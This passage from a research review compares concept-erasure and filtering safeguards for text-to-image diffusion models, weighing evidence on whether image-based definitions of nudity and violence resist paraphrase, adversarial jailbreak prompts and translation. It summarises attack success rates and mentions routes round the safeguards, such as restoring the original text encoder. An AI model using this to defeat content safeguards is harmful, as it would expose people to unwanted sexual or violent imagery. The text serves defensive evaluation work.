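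Liu and colleagues tested how Latent Guard handles missing keywords. They trained it on 578 of the 723 concepts in CoPro, the dataset that Kim's team later used to test Safe Denoiser, and kept the other 145 for testing. They also replaced the concepts in the test prompts with synonyms or adversarial text. They report that Latent Guard detects concepts beyond their exact wording, including in some adversarial prompts.

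These tests have two limits. Although the 145 concepts are new to the network, a developer still has to add their names to the blacklist. The tests also measure whether Latent Guard classifies prompts correctly, not whether the generator draws something unsafe. A prompt like "japanese body" could be classified as safe and still produce a nude.

*InGuard* uses a simpler classifier that grades risk from the average of a prompt's vectors. A vision-language model wrote most of the training prompts by describing real internet images, which should make them more varied than prompts that a language model invents. The classifier assigned the right level of pornographic risk to 93.0% to 93.8% of test prompts, compared with 90.7% for the better of two separate text classifiers. The test prompts came from different images but the same writing process, so the result is stronger evidence that the classifier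 can handle new scenes than that it can handle unfamiliar phrasing.

### Safe-CLIP sends unsafe text towards safe photographs

Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to use images for this purpose in *Safe-CLIP*. They retrained CLIP to give an unsafe sentence or picture nearly the same vector as a safe version of it. Stable Diffusion could then use the new text encoder without any other changes.

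Their dataset, ViSU, has 165,000 groups of four items: a COCO photograph, its caption, an unsafe version of the caption and an unsafe picture. To write the unsafe captions, the team fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe sentences. They then trained it with DPO to prefer captions that were clearly unsafe but stayed close to the original. The unsafe captions cover twenty categories, including violence, nudity and drug use. An image generator produced the unsafe pictures from these captions.

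Let T and V be the text and image encoders in training, and T₀ and V₀ frozen copies of the originals. Let t and v be a safe caption and photograph, and t\* and v\* their unsafe versions. One loss moves each unsafe item directly towards its safe version:

$$-\cos\big(T(t^*),\,T_0(t)\big)-\cos\big(V(v^*),\,V_0(v)\big)$$

Another loss does the same between text and images, using a contrastive loss similar to Latent Guard's. The unsafe caption has to match the safe photograph better than it matches other photographs, and the unsafe picture has to match the safe caption better than it matches other captions. These two losses alone would make the encoders worse at handling ordinary material, so a third loss keeps the vectors of safe captions and photographs close to their original values, and a fourth preserves the match between each photograph and its caption.

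The unsafe pictures, however, do not influence image generation. Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder, and the loss terms containing v\* change only the image encoder, because each loss compares an encoder in training with a frozen one. The text encoder learns what is unsafe from unsafe captions, and the safe photographs serve only as targets for the embeddings of those captions. The unsafe pictures would affect generation if a loss term pushed captions away from V₀(v\*), but none of the four losses includes such a term.

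Poppi and colleagues tested the new text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using NudeNet and Q16 together to identify unsafe images.

| Test prompts | Unsafe with original CLIP | Unsafe with Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| I2P, all categories | 35.7% | 22.2% |
| I2P, sexual | 24.8% | 15.9% |
| ViSU, all categories | 26.2% | 3.6% |
| ViSU, sexual | 24.4% | 4.1% |

The overall rate fell by 13.5 percentage points on I2P and 22.6 points on ViSU. The sexual prompts allow the clearest comparison, because the original model produced unsafe images at almost the same rate on both sets. Safe-CLIP removed about five sixths of those images on ViSU but only about a third on I2P.

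The difference probably comes from the wording. The same language model generated the training captions and ViSU's test prompts, whereas people wrote the I2P prompts. GPT-3.5 classified the text of 79.1% of ViSU's unsafe sentences as unsafe, but only 13.9% of the I2P prompts. Safe-CLIP therefore works well when the words themselves are unsafe, and much less well when an innocent-looking prompt leads to an unsafe picture. On I2P, the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion did better than Safe-CLIP without any training. Its rate was 17.7%, and adding Safe-CLIP lowered it only to 17.5%.

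The unsafe pictures do affect image search, which uses both encoders. When the team searched with unsafe captions in a collection that included real nude photographs, the top result was unsafe 57.1% of the time with the original CLIP and 8.4% with Safe-CLIP. When they used the nude photographs to search for text, the rate fell from 65.6% to 28.8%. So what Safe-CLIP learned from generated pictures partly carried over to real ones. It carried over less well to photographs of other harms, such as discrimination, where the same rate fell only from 41.4% to 34.5%.

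### Aligning the text encoder without images

If the unsafe pictures don't affect generation, a developer might not need images. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains the text encoder in seconds on pairs of prompts such as "a topless woman in garden" and "a woman in summer dress in garden". A second network, the discriminator, learns to classify individual token vectors by whether they came from a safe or an unsafe prompt. The encoder learns to make the two kinds of vectors indistinguishable, while a preservation loss keeps the vectors of safe prompts close to their original positions.

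Farashah and colleagues derive a bound that explains why this should work. Let R_unsafe and R_safe be the probabilities that the generator draws the concept for an unsafe and a safe prompt. Then

$$R_{\text{unsafe}} \le R_{\text{safe}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_H$$

Here d_H/2 is the largest gap, across all classifiers in a set H, between the share of unsafe prompts a classifier flags and the share of safe prompts it flags. Suppose the best classifier flags 30% of unsafe prompts and 20% of safe ones, and safe prompts lead to nudity 1% of the time. Unsafe prompts can then lead to nudity at most 11% of the time. The generator receives only the vectors, so if no classifier can separate the two groups, the generator can't produce different results for them either.

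This guarantee covers only prompts from the same distribution as the unsafe prompts in the formula, and an attacker can choose prompts outside that distribution. It also requires the set H to include classifiers that reproduce the generator's own response to the vectors. TEA's discriminator might miss a difference that the generator responds to, and training would then not remove it.

Even so, Farashah and colleagues report that TEA was the most robust to adversarial prompts of the methods they compared on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and had the lowest attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5. TEA doesn't train on attack prompts, so these results are evidence that matched text alone can teach an encoder to handle some unfamiliar wording.

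### Finding prototypes in pictures

Violence includes gunfights, riots and bloodshed, so a single direction describes it poorly. In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead use images to find sixteen prototypes for each broad concept.

The method starts with 400 prompts containing the unsafe concept and 400 matching prompts without it. The generator draws four images for each prompt, using the same random seeds within a pair. CLIP's image encoder converts every image to a vector, and for each prompt pair the program subtracts the safe images' vectors from the unsafe images' vectors. If it uses every combination, this gives 400 × 4 × 4 = 6,400 differences. As with DUO's pairs, whatever the two images share should largely cancel out. K-means clustering then sorts the differences into sixteen groups, and the centre of each group becomes an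 image prototype.

The generator can't use these image vectors as prompts, so for each one the team searches for a sequence of artificial token vectors that CLIP's text encoder converts to a vector pointing in the same direction. During sampling, the program selects the text prototype closest to the user's prompt and steers generation away from it, much as Safe Latent Diffusion steers away from unsafe words.

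The prototypes come from images, but the decision to use one depends on the prompt. If the prompt's vector isn't close enough to any prototype, the program applies no safety guidance. An image-based definition can therefore miss an unusual request, as a list of words can, because the encoder may place the request too far from every prototype.

The method handled unfamiliar prompts well. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the share of I2P images that Q16 flagged from 35.6% to 5.2%, compared with 8.8% for SAFREE. It also cut the success rate of Ring-A-Bell attacks from 71.3% to 6.7%, compared with 22.4% for SAFREE. However, its FID was worse than SAFREE's (45.1 vs. 36.3).

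Cai and colleagues also increased the number of prototypes from one to sixteen, which gradually reduced both nudity and the match between images and prompts. More prototypes evidently cover more of the concept, but this experiment doesn't show whether the prototypes need to come from images. Clustering the vectors of the 400 unsafe prompts would be a natural comparison.

### Redirecting words as the picture takes shape

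*SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Latent Guard's) addresses the weakness in that decision by also using the half-finished picture. At every denoising step, a small network takes the prompt vectors, the noisy latent and the time step, and classifies the combination as safe or unsafe. If it is unsafe, the network changes the prompt vectors for the next few steps. STG also uses the image to adjust the prompt, but SafeRedir learns its corrections in advance, so it doesn't have to calculate a gradient through the generator.

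The corrections come from pairs of prompts that differ only in the unsafe concept. For each token, the network learns to predict the difference between the safe and unsafe vectors. It also predicts a mask m, which limits the change to the tokens that differ most between the two prompts, and a strength α for each token. The new vector is

$$\hat p = p + \alpha\,\|p\|\,\tilde\Delta$$

where Δ̃ is the predicted difference after masking, scaled to length one. Unlike SAFREE, which only removes an unsafe component, SafeRedir moves the word towards a safe replacement.

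Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of detector with different inputs and tested it on prompts outside its training set. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over all denoising steps. IGMU is a standard set of test prompts, while MMA-Diffusion contains only adversarial prompts for sexual images.

| Detector's input | IGMU | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 89.2% | 51.7% |
| Latent only | 67.0% | 42.4% |
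| Prompt and latent | 99.5% | 64.3% |
| Prompt, latent and time step | 99.7% | 74.7% |

This is good evidence that the picture provides information missing from the prompt. It is most useful when combined with the text, since the latent-only detector did little better than chance in the early steps.

SafeRedir acts if its detector flags an image at any step. By that measure, the full detector caught 99.6% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, but the prompt-only version caught 93.5% and even the latent-only version caught 90.1%. Each detector has dozens of chances to flag an image, and because the set contains only unsafe prompts, these results don't measure how often it would also flag safe ones.

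The complete system did well on Stable Diffusion. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced nudity, so lower is better.

| Method | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRedir | 0.7% | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.9% | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| ESD | 11.5% | 5.9% | 56.3% |
| Safe-CLIP | 26.8% | 14.9% | 47.3% |
| SafeGen | 35.7% | 27.4% | 49.2% |

AdvUnlearn, a keyword-defined method, did better than SafeRedir on two of the three tests, so image information is not the only way to deal with unfamiliar wording. SafeRedir's 1.7% is also not comparable with SAFREE's 58.5%, because scores vary between studies. ESD let through 5.9% of MMA-Diffusion prompts in these tests but 87.3% in the tests by Yoon and colleagues.

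Liu and colleagues also designed an attack to evade SafeRedir's detector. It succeeded on 1.6% to 7.8% of prompts, depending on how much weight they put on evasion. With no weight on evasion, it should be the same as UnlearnDiffAtk, which succeeded on 9.4%. An attacker who knows about the defence shouldn't do worse than one who doesn't, so a better-designed attack might succeed more often.

### Which of these definitions are visual

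| Method | How it marks the region | Unsafe examples | Role of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE and SAGE | Subspace | Words and phrases | None |
| Latent Guard | Learned similarity to each concept | Concept names and prompts | None |
| InGuard's prompt classifier | Boundary | Prompts | A model describes them to write the prompts |
| TEA | Boundary that training tries to remove | Prompts | None |
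| Safe-CLIP's text encoder | Learned move from unsafe to safe vectors | Captions | Safe photographs serve as targets |
| Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure | Sixteen prototypes per broad concept | Generated images | They determine the prototypes |
| SafeRedir | Boundary and learned corrections | Prompts and the latents they produce | They help to decide when and how to act |

Of these methods, only Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure relies mainly on images, using the differences between them to determine what to steer away from. SafeRedir is a hybrid because its detector learns from latents as well as text, but it derives the safe replacement for each word entirely from pairs of prompts.

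SAFREE, SAGE, Latent Guard and TEA use broader forms of text supervision. They can recognise phrases that no one listed, but they learn what is unsafe from language. InGuard's prompt classifier belongs with them because it never receives images, even though its training prompts describe real ones. Safe-CLIP's definitions of safe and unsafe content are both visual when someone uses its image encoder to search with a photograph. When Stable Diffusion uses its text encoder, only the definition of safe content is visual.

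## Do visual definitions hold for unseen phrasings?

A visual definition is supposed to work on wording that nobody anticipated, and the SafeGen, DUO and Co-Erasing papers all report good results on such wording. Results from other teams' tests are more mixed, partly because "unseen phrasing" can mean four different things.

### Four kinds of test

The easiest test is an ordinary paraphrase, such as "naked" instead of "nude".

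An indirect description leads to nudity without asking for it, as "japanese body" does. Many I2P prompts are of this kind.

Adversarial prompts usually come from published sets such as Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D. These prompts were typically prepared on another model, so they test whether an existing attack also works on the protected model.

In the last kind of test, the attacker has the protected model's weights and searches for a prompt or vector that makes the model generate the concept again. The vector may not correspond to any words, so a method could handle every phrasing and still fail this test.

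Erasing a concept for ordinary prompts doesn't guarantee that it stays erased for adversarial ones. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) measured how often erased concepts reappeared in Stable Diffusion's images. The unprotected model reproduced them for 96.1% of ordinary prompts and 95.0% of adversarial ones. With ESD, the rate was 26.5% on ordinary prompts but 66.7% on adversarial ones. With UCE, the rates were 18.5% and 36.9%. Receler, a method that trains against attacks, stayed at about 15% on both. Like ESD and UCE, it defines the concept with words, so a method can perform about equally well on these two kinds of prompt without using images.

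### SafeGen in other teams' hands

Four teams have used SafeGen as a baseline on Stable Diffusion 1.4 when presenting their own methods. They had much more reason to tune their own methods than to tune SafeGen, so the fairest comparison in their papers is between SafeGen and ESD, neither of which they invented.

In *Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024) present Embedding Sanitizer, a network that scores each token in a prompt and subtracts the harmful part from that token's vector. They count the exposed body parts that NudeNet finds, including its least confident detections. *SafeGuider*, which edits the vectors of unsafe prompts, generates three images per prompt and reports how often NudeNet finds nudity. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) present an add-on network called SafePatch. They mostly count an image as unsafe if either Q16 or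 NudeNet flags it, and ignore NudeNet detections with a confidence below 0.7.

The table shows how much unsafe content remained, so lower is better. For Qiu's team, this is a percentage of the exposed body parts in the original model's images. For the other two, it is a percentage of attacks or images.

| Prompts | Tested by | SafeGen | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual | Qiu and colleagues | 56.2% | 27.3% |
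| I2P, sexual | *SafeGuider* | 54.1% | 32.4% |
| I2P, sexual | Meng and colleagues | 7% | 10% |
| SneakyPrompt | Qiu and colleagues | 55.8% | 29.4% |
| SneakyPrompt | *SafeGuider* | 15.0% | 38.5% |
| SneakyPrompt | Meng and colleagues | 57% | 36% |
| Ring-A-Bell, nudity | Qiu and colleagues | 18.8% | 68.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell, nudity | *SafeGuider* | 41.0% | 84.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell, nudity | Meng and colleagues | 24% | 21% |
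| MMA-Diffusion | Qiu and colleagues | 5.5% | 24.0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | *SafeGuider* | 19.1% | 51.1% |
| P4D | *SafeGuider* | 70.0% | 77.9% |

The first two teams agree on three of the four prompt sets they share. SafeGen did much better than ESD on Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, and much worse on I2P. Qiu and colleagues think SafeGen resists attacks because its text-agnostic design makes it less sensitive to synonyms. This explanation doesn't fit their SneakyPrompt result well, because those prompts also replace sensitive words and SafeGen removed less than half of the nudity.

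The I2P results are surprising because an image-based definition should help with harmless-looking prompts from real users. One possible reason is that SafeGen was trained on 100 pornographic photographs, while many I2P prompts are for paintings and digital art. A nude in an oil painting may not resemble the training examples closely enough. If so, SafeGen depends less than ESD on wording but more on visual style. None of the four teams tested this.

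The two methods performed about equally on more direct requests. Meng and colleagues used 200 explicit prompts written by ChatGPT, and SafeGen removed 98.6% of the nudity while ESD removed 97.2%. On the "[country] body" prompts, which contain no sexual words, SafeGen removed 91.3% and ESD removed 91.7%, so ESD's one keyword did as well as SafeGen's photographs.

The fourth team's results are the most favourable to SafeGen. *PromptSafe* used sexual prompts from I2P and an image classifier, the UD checker, which flagged 72.6% of the original model's images, 13.9% of UCE's and 2.5% of SafeGen's. The percentages match whole numbers out of 201, so SafeGen failed on about five prompts. The comparison did not include ESD.

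### Why the results disagree

The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. In *SafeGuider*'s tests with SneakyPrompt, 15.0% of attacks succeeded against SafeGen and 38.5% against ESD, but the two removed similar shares of exposed body parts, 85.6% for SafeGen and 83.6% for ESD. ESD presumably left nudity in more pictures but fewer exposed parts in each.

The measured rate of unsafe images also depends on the detector. Qiu's team counted even NudeNet's least confident detections, which may include the outline of a body under SafeGen's mosaic. Q16 can also flag images for reasons unrelated to nudity. In the SneakyPrompt test by Meng and colleagues, 57% of SafeGen's images counted as unsafe, slightly more than the 55% for the unprotected model. Meng's team warns that Q16 exaggerates. When they checked SafePatch's images by hand, its rate fell from 9% to zero, but they report no such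 check for SafeGen.

Results for DUO also suggest that Q16 may penalise damaged pictures. Shin and colleagues used Q16 to grade DUO's violence training. At β = 500, DUO blocked 75.3% of prompts. The more aggressive β = 250 blocked only 60.7%, although similarity to the original pictures fell from 0.63 to 0.32. Training harder against violence shouldn't produce more of it, so it is more likely that Q16 classifies badly distorted pictures as disturbing. SafeGen distorts pictures by design.

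The teams may not even have tested the same SafeGen. Its effect on harmless COCO captions gives a rough idea of how strongly each version intervened:

| Tested by | CLIP score, original | CLIP score, SafeGen | SafeGen on sexual I2P prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 31.31 | 31.26 | Poor |
| *SafeGuider* | 28.41 | 28.33 | Poor |
| Meng and colleagues | 31.28 | 30.61 | Good |
| *PromptSafe* | 26.56 | 24.64 | Very good |

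SafeGen suppressed nudity best in the tests where it also did the most damage to ordinary pictures. Four results can't establish a trend, but they are consistent with the teams having used different strengths or versions of SafeGen. Other details also suggest this. In the last two tests, SafeGen cut the share of violent I2P prompts that gave flagged images from 32% to 13% and from 28% to 10%, although its published version trains only on nudity. *PromptSafe* reports 3.27 seconds per image for SafeGen and 0.58 for the original model. The two have the same layers, so they should run at the same speed unless the team used different settings.

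The prompts probably differed as well, since SneakyPrompt is a program for producing prompts and different teams can end up with different sets.

Qiu's team and *SafeGuider* agree on MMA-Diffusion, but the SafeRedir experiments contradict their results. In those experiments, SafeGen let through far more of the MMA-Diffusion prompts than ESD did. SafeGen clearly resists some unfamiliar wording, but studies differ on whether it does so better than ESD.

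### Outside tests of DUO and Co-Erasing

There is less outside evidence on DUO, and it is more favorable. Shin and colleagues retrained DUO from the published code to add guidance on top, so they were not trying to outperform it. At β = 500, the retrained DUO did about as well on Ring-A-Bell as its developers had reported.

This replication is useful, but it used the same base model, attack and detector as the original experiments. It shows that DUO's result is reproducible, but not that it extends to new kinds of wording. The tables also include no keyword-defined method on its own, so they can't show whether DUO's matched images gave it an advantage.

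The evidence is less reassuring for vectors found with access to the weights. Shin's team found that DUO models still respond to them, but didn't measure how often an attacker could use one to get a nude picture. When DUO's developers tested that attack, they got mostly corrupted images, so the models may block such vectors in practice while keeping much of what they were supposed to forget.

The main outside test of Co-Erasing is in the TICoE paper, where Li and colleagues erased guns from Stable Diffusion. They compared Co-Erasing with four methods that define the concept by keyword, including Forget-Me-Not (FMN), which retrains the model's attention to the erased word. The table shows how often guns still appeared.

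| Method | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 20% | 47% |
| UCE | 8% | 36% | 8% |
| SPM | 22% | 60% | 24% |
| FMN | 26% | 64% | 26% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| TICoE | 0% | 2% | 4% |

Co-Erasing did better than all four keyword-defined methods on ordinary prompts and on the UnlearnDiffAtk attack, but UCE did better than Co-Erasing on the P4D attack. ESD did better than UCE on UnlearnDiffAtk but was nearly six times worse on P4D, so the ranking of the methods depends on which attack is used.

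Guns are also a fairly narrow visual category. For nudity, Co-Erasing did much worse in the same team's tests than in its developers' own, partly because the scoring was stricter. In the EBSG team's tests on the seven I2P categories, it did no better than the unprotected model. So far, its good results have not carried over well to broader concepts or other teams' measures.

### Stronger text-based rivals

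ESD dates from 2023, and outperforming it is now weak evidence that a method works well. Farashah and colleagues compared newer methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using NudeNet and three sets of adversarial prompts: MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. On average, 92.6% of the prompts succeeded against the unprotected model, 56.0% against Safe-CLIP and 32.6% against ESD. The rates were 1.4% for AdvUnlearn, 1.2% for DES and 1.1% for the team's own method, TEA.

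DES and TEA both retrain the text encoder, and TEA needed only 250 pairs of prompts. Resisting unseen adversarial wording therefore doesn't require a visual definition, at least on this model. Text-based protection was less complete on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time against TEA, about 25% against DES and SAFREE, and 42.8% against the original model.

Farashah's team also ran three attacks with full access to the protected models. They report that all three succeeded least often against TEA, and that methods acting on the text encoder generally resisted attack better than the others. But TEA leaves the image generator unchanged, so anyone running an open model could remove the protection by putting the original text encoder back. Undoing SafeGen or DUO means restoring part of the generator.

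None of the three visually defined methods appears in that comparison or in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), which tests its method against fifteen others on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and eleven on Stable Diffusion 3. Visually defined methods have mostly been tested against early keyword erasure, while the strongest text-based methods have been tested against one another.

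The few direct comparisons have mixed results. AdvUnlearn was far more robust than SafeGen in the SafeRedir experiments. But in the Co-Erasing developers' tests of their own method, an attack with newly learned vectors succeeded about twice as often against AdvUnlearn as against Co-Erasing. This is the best evidence that images might help where text-based training fails.

### What else could produce a better score

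Even if SafeGen or Co-Erasing consistently outperformed ESD, that would not show that using images caused the improvement, because both methods differ from ESD in several ways.

The choice of layers can confound comparisons between visual and text-based methods. SafeGen and DUO both leave cross-attention unchanged, and ESD works much better on sexual prompts when it does the same. Comparing either with the version of ESD that edits cross-attention would therefore give the visual method an advantage unrelated to its use of images.

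The amount of data also differs. ESD gets one word, while the visual methods get a hundred or more images. In Co-Erasing's own experiments, using ten words instead of one removed much of the difference in results.

Suppression strength may matter most of all. Embedding Sanitizer uses no images, and its training includes a penalty for changing harmless prompts. Qiu and colleagues varied the weight of that penalty:

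| Weight on harmless prompts | Nudity removed, MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 27.07 |
| 0.001 | 90.1% | 30.67 |
| 0.01 (default) | 85.2% | 31.00 |
| 0.1 | 48.0% | 31.25 |

SafeGen removed 94.5% on the same prompts. It beats the text-only method at that method's default setting and narrowly loses to it at the strongest setting, which does a lot of damage to ordinary pictures. PromptSafe's results vary even more with its settings. Raising its safety weight from 0.1 to 0.8 cut the share of unsafe images from 66.5% to 1.0%, but also lowered the CLIP score from 26.33 to 20.34. Lowering DUO's β from 2000 to 500 roughly doubled its success rate on Ring-A-Bell. Most of the differences between visual and keyword definitions are smaller than these changes within a single method.

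Qiu's team also combined Embedding Sanitizer with other safeguards. If images cover requests that words miss, adding SafeGen to a text-only method should help more than adding another method based on words. It didn't:

| Defence | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Sanitizer | 90.9% | 99.1% | 85.2% |
| With SafeGen | 86.4% | 98.6% | 93.8% |
| With ESD | 95.0% | 99.4% | 98.6% |

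These are removal rates, so higher is better. SafeGen improved the result on MMA-Diffusion but made the other two slightly worse, while ESD improved all three. ESD also lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions to 28.85, compared with 30.97 for the combination with SafeGen, so it may have intervened more strongly. This is the same confounder as before, but here it favours the word-based method.

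### Images and text in the same component

A cleaner comparison would put both kinds of supervision into the same part of the model. *PromptSafe* comes fairly close. Like the earlier PromptGuard, it learns "soft prompts", vectors that the system adds in front of the user's prompt. PromptGuard trains on 760 unsafe images, each with an edited safe version, while PromptSafe trains on 572 unsafe prompts and their safe rewrites, with no images.

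PromptGuard and PromptSafe each let through 1.99% of the sexual I2P prompts. On MMA-Diffusion, PromptGuard let through 3.0% and PromptSafe 1.5%, a difference of three images if the test used about 200 prompts, as the percentages suggest. On five I2P categories that PromptSafe was not trained on, such as hate and self-harm, PromptGuard let through 4.5% and PromptSafe 2.0%.

This comparison shows no sign that images helped, but supervision was not the only difference. PromptSafe's loss pushes predictions away from the unsafe version as well as towards the safe one, and a separate classifier adjusts the strength of the soft prompt for each request. PromptSafe also appears to use the same kind of image checker to filter its training prompts and to grade its results.

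TICoE's gun experiment, which gave ESD and Co-Erasing the same bank of phrases, is the closest anyone has come to varying words and images separately. The results favoured images, but TICoE's own ablation shows that such a conclusion can depend on the attack used. Removing its visual component made UnlearnDiffAtk more successful but lowered P4D's success rate from 4% to zero.

### The experiment that would settle it

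A controlled comparison would train several versions of one generator with the same trainable layers, the same loss (such as ESD's) and the same number of steps, changing only how the concept is defined. One version would get a single keyword, another a bank of phrases, another a set of example images, and another both phrases and images. A fifth would get safe images, to check whether any extra variation in training has the same effect.

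For a fair comparison, the text-based definitions would need proper tuning. *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports that the best wording for erasing nudity varies with both the model and the erasure method, so a badly chosen keyword would make image-based definitions look better than they are.

Researchers would also have to control for the strength of the training. They could train each version at several settings and compare those that damage harmless pictures equally. They could then run the four kinds of test separately, optimising new attacks against each finished model and using a detector that wasn't used to choose the training data.

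If the visual definition itself matters, the versions should perform about equally on paraphrases but differ on indirect descriptions, where the phrase bank has gaps that the images may not have. If images help only by adding variety or strength, the phrase bank or the harmless images should work just as well.

None of these papers reports such an experiment. It wouldn't need unusual resources, at least on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where ESD and SafeGen need little training and Co-Erasing's example pictures take only minutes to generate.

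## Do visual definitions hold across languages?

Translating a prompt changes nearly every word in it, which is more than most English paraphrases change. Most of the world's users don't write in English, so a safeguard that works only in English would fail them in ordinary use, even when no one is trying to evade it.

### Why protection might carry over

The argument for visual definitions applies to other languages as well as to English paraphrases. A generator that correctly follows a request for a naked woman draws a naked body whether the request is in English or Spanish. A method that suppresses the visual features of nudity should therefore work for both prompts, even if its developers didn't consider Spanish.

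The argument applies most directly to a classifier that never receives the prompt, such as the latent detector in *InGuard*, because the user's language can affect it only by changing the picture. In SafeGen and DUO, corrections learned without a prompt must still work when a Spanish prompt influences generation. If Qiu and colleagues are right that SafeGen is less sensitive to synonyms, it may also be less sensitive to translations, but they didn't suggest this.

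The text encoder has to handle the prompt's language, or the model won't draw what the user asked for and there will be nothing to suppress. The exemplars also have to cover how the concept looks in images generated from other languages, which may differ from how it looks in images generated from English. *SoS* (2026) examines how far image generators respond to a prompt's language instead of its meaning, testing seven models with prompts about 171 cultural identities in 14 languages. It notes that a prompt and its translation can produce very different images, often with cultural stereotypes associated with the language.

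This is a problem for the premise that different languages lead to the same visual features. It may matter little for nudity, since a naked body looks much the same anywhere, although all of DUO's unsafe pictures came from the English word "naked". It probably matters more for hate or suggestive poses, because gestures, symbols and clothing mean different things in different places. A hundred exemplars from one culture could easily leave out what counts as hateful in another.

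A good multilingual encoder might help keyword-defined methods just as much. If it gives "desnuda" nearly the same vector as "naked", erasing the English word will also weaken the Spanish one. A visual definition therefore has an advantage only when the generator can draw what a foreign phrase describes, but represents the phrase differently enough that the keyword training doesn't affect it.

### Seven methods in five languages

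The most detailed multilingual results come from *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5: Safe Latent Diffusion, ESD, UCE, Receler, MACE, AC and Selective Amnesia. AC trains the model to treat the unwanted concept as a harmless alternative, and Selective Amnesia adapts a technique for controlling what a network forgets as it learns new things.

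The seven methods in the benchmark don't include SafeGen, DUO or any other safety method trained on example images. The benchmark therefore shows how other kinds of erasure perform on translated prompts, but doesn't test whether visual definitions hold across languages.

It covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon or game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). For each concept, a language model listed related attributes, such as "war" and "bloodshed" for violence. It then wrote about 10,000 English prompts, each combining up to three attributes. Many of the prompts describe a scene without naming the concept. Moon and colleagues picked 1,000 of these prompts at random and had a language model translate them into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese.

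The table shows the average share of images that Q16 flagged for the three unsafe concepts. The last two columns, calculated from those rates rather than taken from the paper, show each method's rate as a percentage of the unprotected model's rate in the same setting, so lower is better.

| Method | Flagged, English | Flagged, translated | Left over, English | Left over, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
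| None | 0.647 | 0.322 | 100% | 100% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.339 | 0.080 | 52% | 25% |
| AC | 0.438 | 0.178 | 68% | 55% |
| ESD | 0.343 | 0.159 | 53% | 49% |
| UCE | 0.603 | 0.248 | 93% | 77% |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.327 | 0.126 | 51% | 39% |
| Receler | 0.272 | 0.085 | 42% | 26% |
| MACE | 0.344 | 0.354 | 53% | 110% |

At face value, erasure works better on translated prompts than on English ones for every method except MACE. ESD's keyword seems to cover other languages slightly better than English, and Safe Latent Diffusion's leftover rate falls by half. This would be surprising, because these methods learned the concept in English.

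There are 10,000 English prompts per concept and 1,000 in each of the other languages. A random sample of 1,000 is large enough that chance can't explain why the unprotected model's rate halved. The cleanest comparison would use the English originals of the same 1,000 prompts, but the benchmark's English rate covers all 10,000.

The paper's detailed results are also inconsistent with its summary. They list translated rates for the unprotected model of 0.301 for nudity, 0.391 for disturbing images and 0.439 for violence. These average 0.377, not the 0.322 in the summary, and the averages for five of the seven methods don't match either. With the detailed figures, ESD leaves 51% of the original rate in translation, UCE 82% and MACE 94%. MACE still does far worse than in English, but it no longer looks worse than no protection.

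The effect of translation also varied by concept, which the averages don't show. ESD protected less against violence in translation, leaving 60% of the original rate compared with 51% in English. For disturbing images, its protection improved, with the remaining share falling from 62% in English to 46% in translation. MACE's poor average comes largely from disturbing images, where its flagged rate rose from 0.243 in English to 0.372 in translation.

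MACE may not cover the translated words, or Q16 may have been reacting to damaged pictures, as it may have done in DUO's violence tests. MACE's unsafe-content versions also did badly on ordinary captions, and their rates on translated prompts were between 0.31 and 0.38 for every concept. The benchmark can't show which explanation is right, because it uses Q16 for all three concepts, including nudity.

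### Safe, or just confused?

The most important result in the table is that the unprotected model's flagged rate fell by half in Spanish and German, although nobody had made it safer in those languages. The most likely reason is that Stable Diffusion 1.5 often failed to parse the translated prompts.

A simple formula shows how this affects the results. If a model understands a share c of the prompts, and a share v of those lead to unsafe pictures, then its unsafe rate is roughly

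$$U = c \times v$$

Suppose the model interprets 90% of English prompts and 45% of translated ones correctly, and 70% of the correctly interpreted prompts lead to unsafe pictures. Its unsafe rates will then be 0.63 and 0.315, close to the benchmark's figures. These inputs are made up, but they show that the rate can halve even though the model is just as likely to draw violence when it interprets the prompt correctly.

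Dividing each method's rate by the unprotected model's rate partly solves this problem. If a safeguard doesn't affect comprehension, c appears in both rates and cancels out. Moon and colleagues instead rank the methods by their raw rates and conclude that Receler and ESD are strongly robust across languages.

Even the ratios can mislead, because the foreign prompts that an English-trained model renders correctly are probably those that most resemble English, such as ones containing the Spanish "violencia". Their vectors are probably close to the English ones, so keyword erasure should work unusually well on them. A model that rendered every prompt correctly would also respond to words that don't resemble English, and the same safeguard could leave much more unsafe content.

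The benchmark's other categories support this explanation. For celebrities, the unprotected model's success rate rose slightly in translation, from 0.628 to 0.686. A celebrity's name usually stays the same in all five languages, so the model can recognise it even if it understands nothing else in the prompt. For artists' styles, the rate fell from 0.638 to 0.438. The artists' names should also survive translation, but more of the picture depends on the other words.

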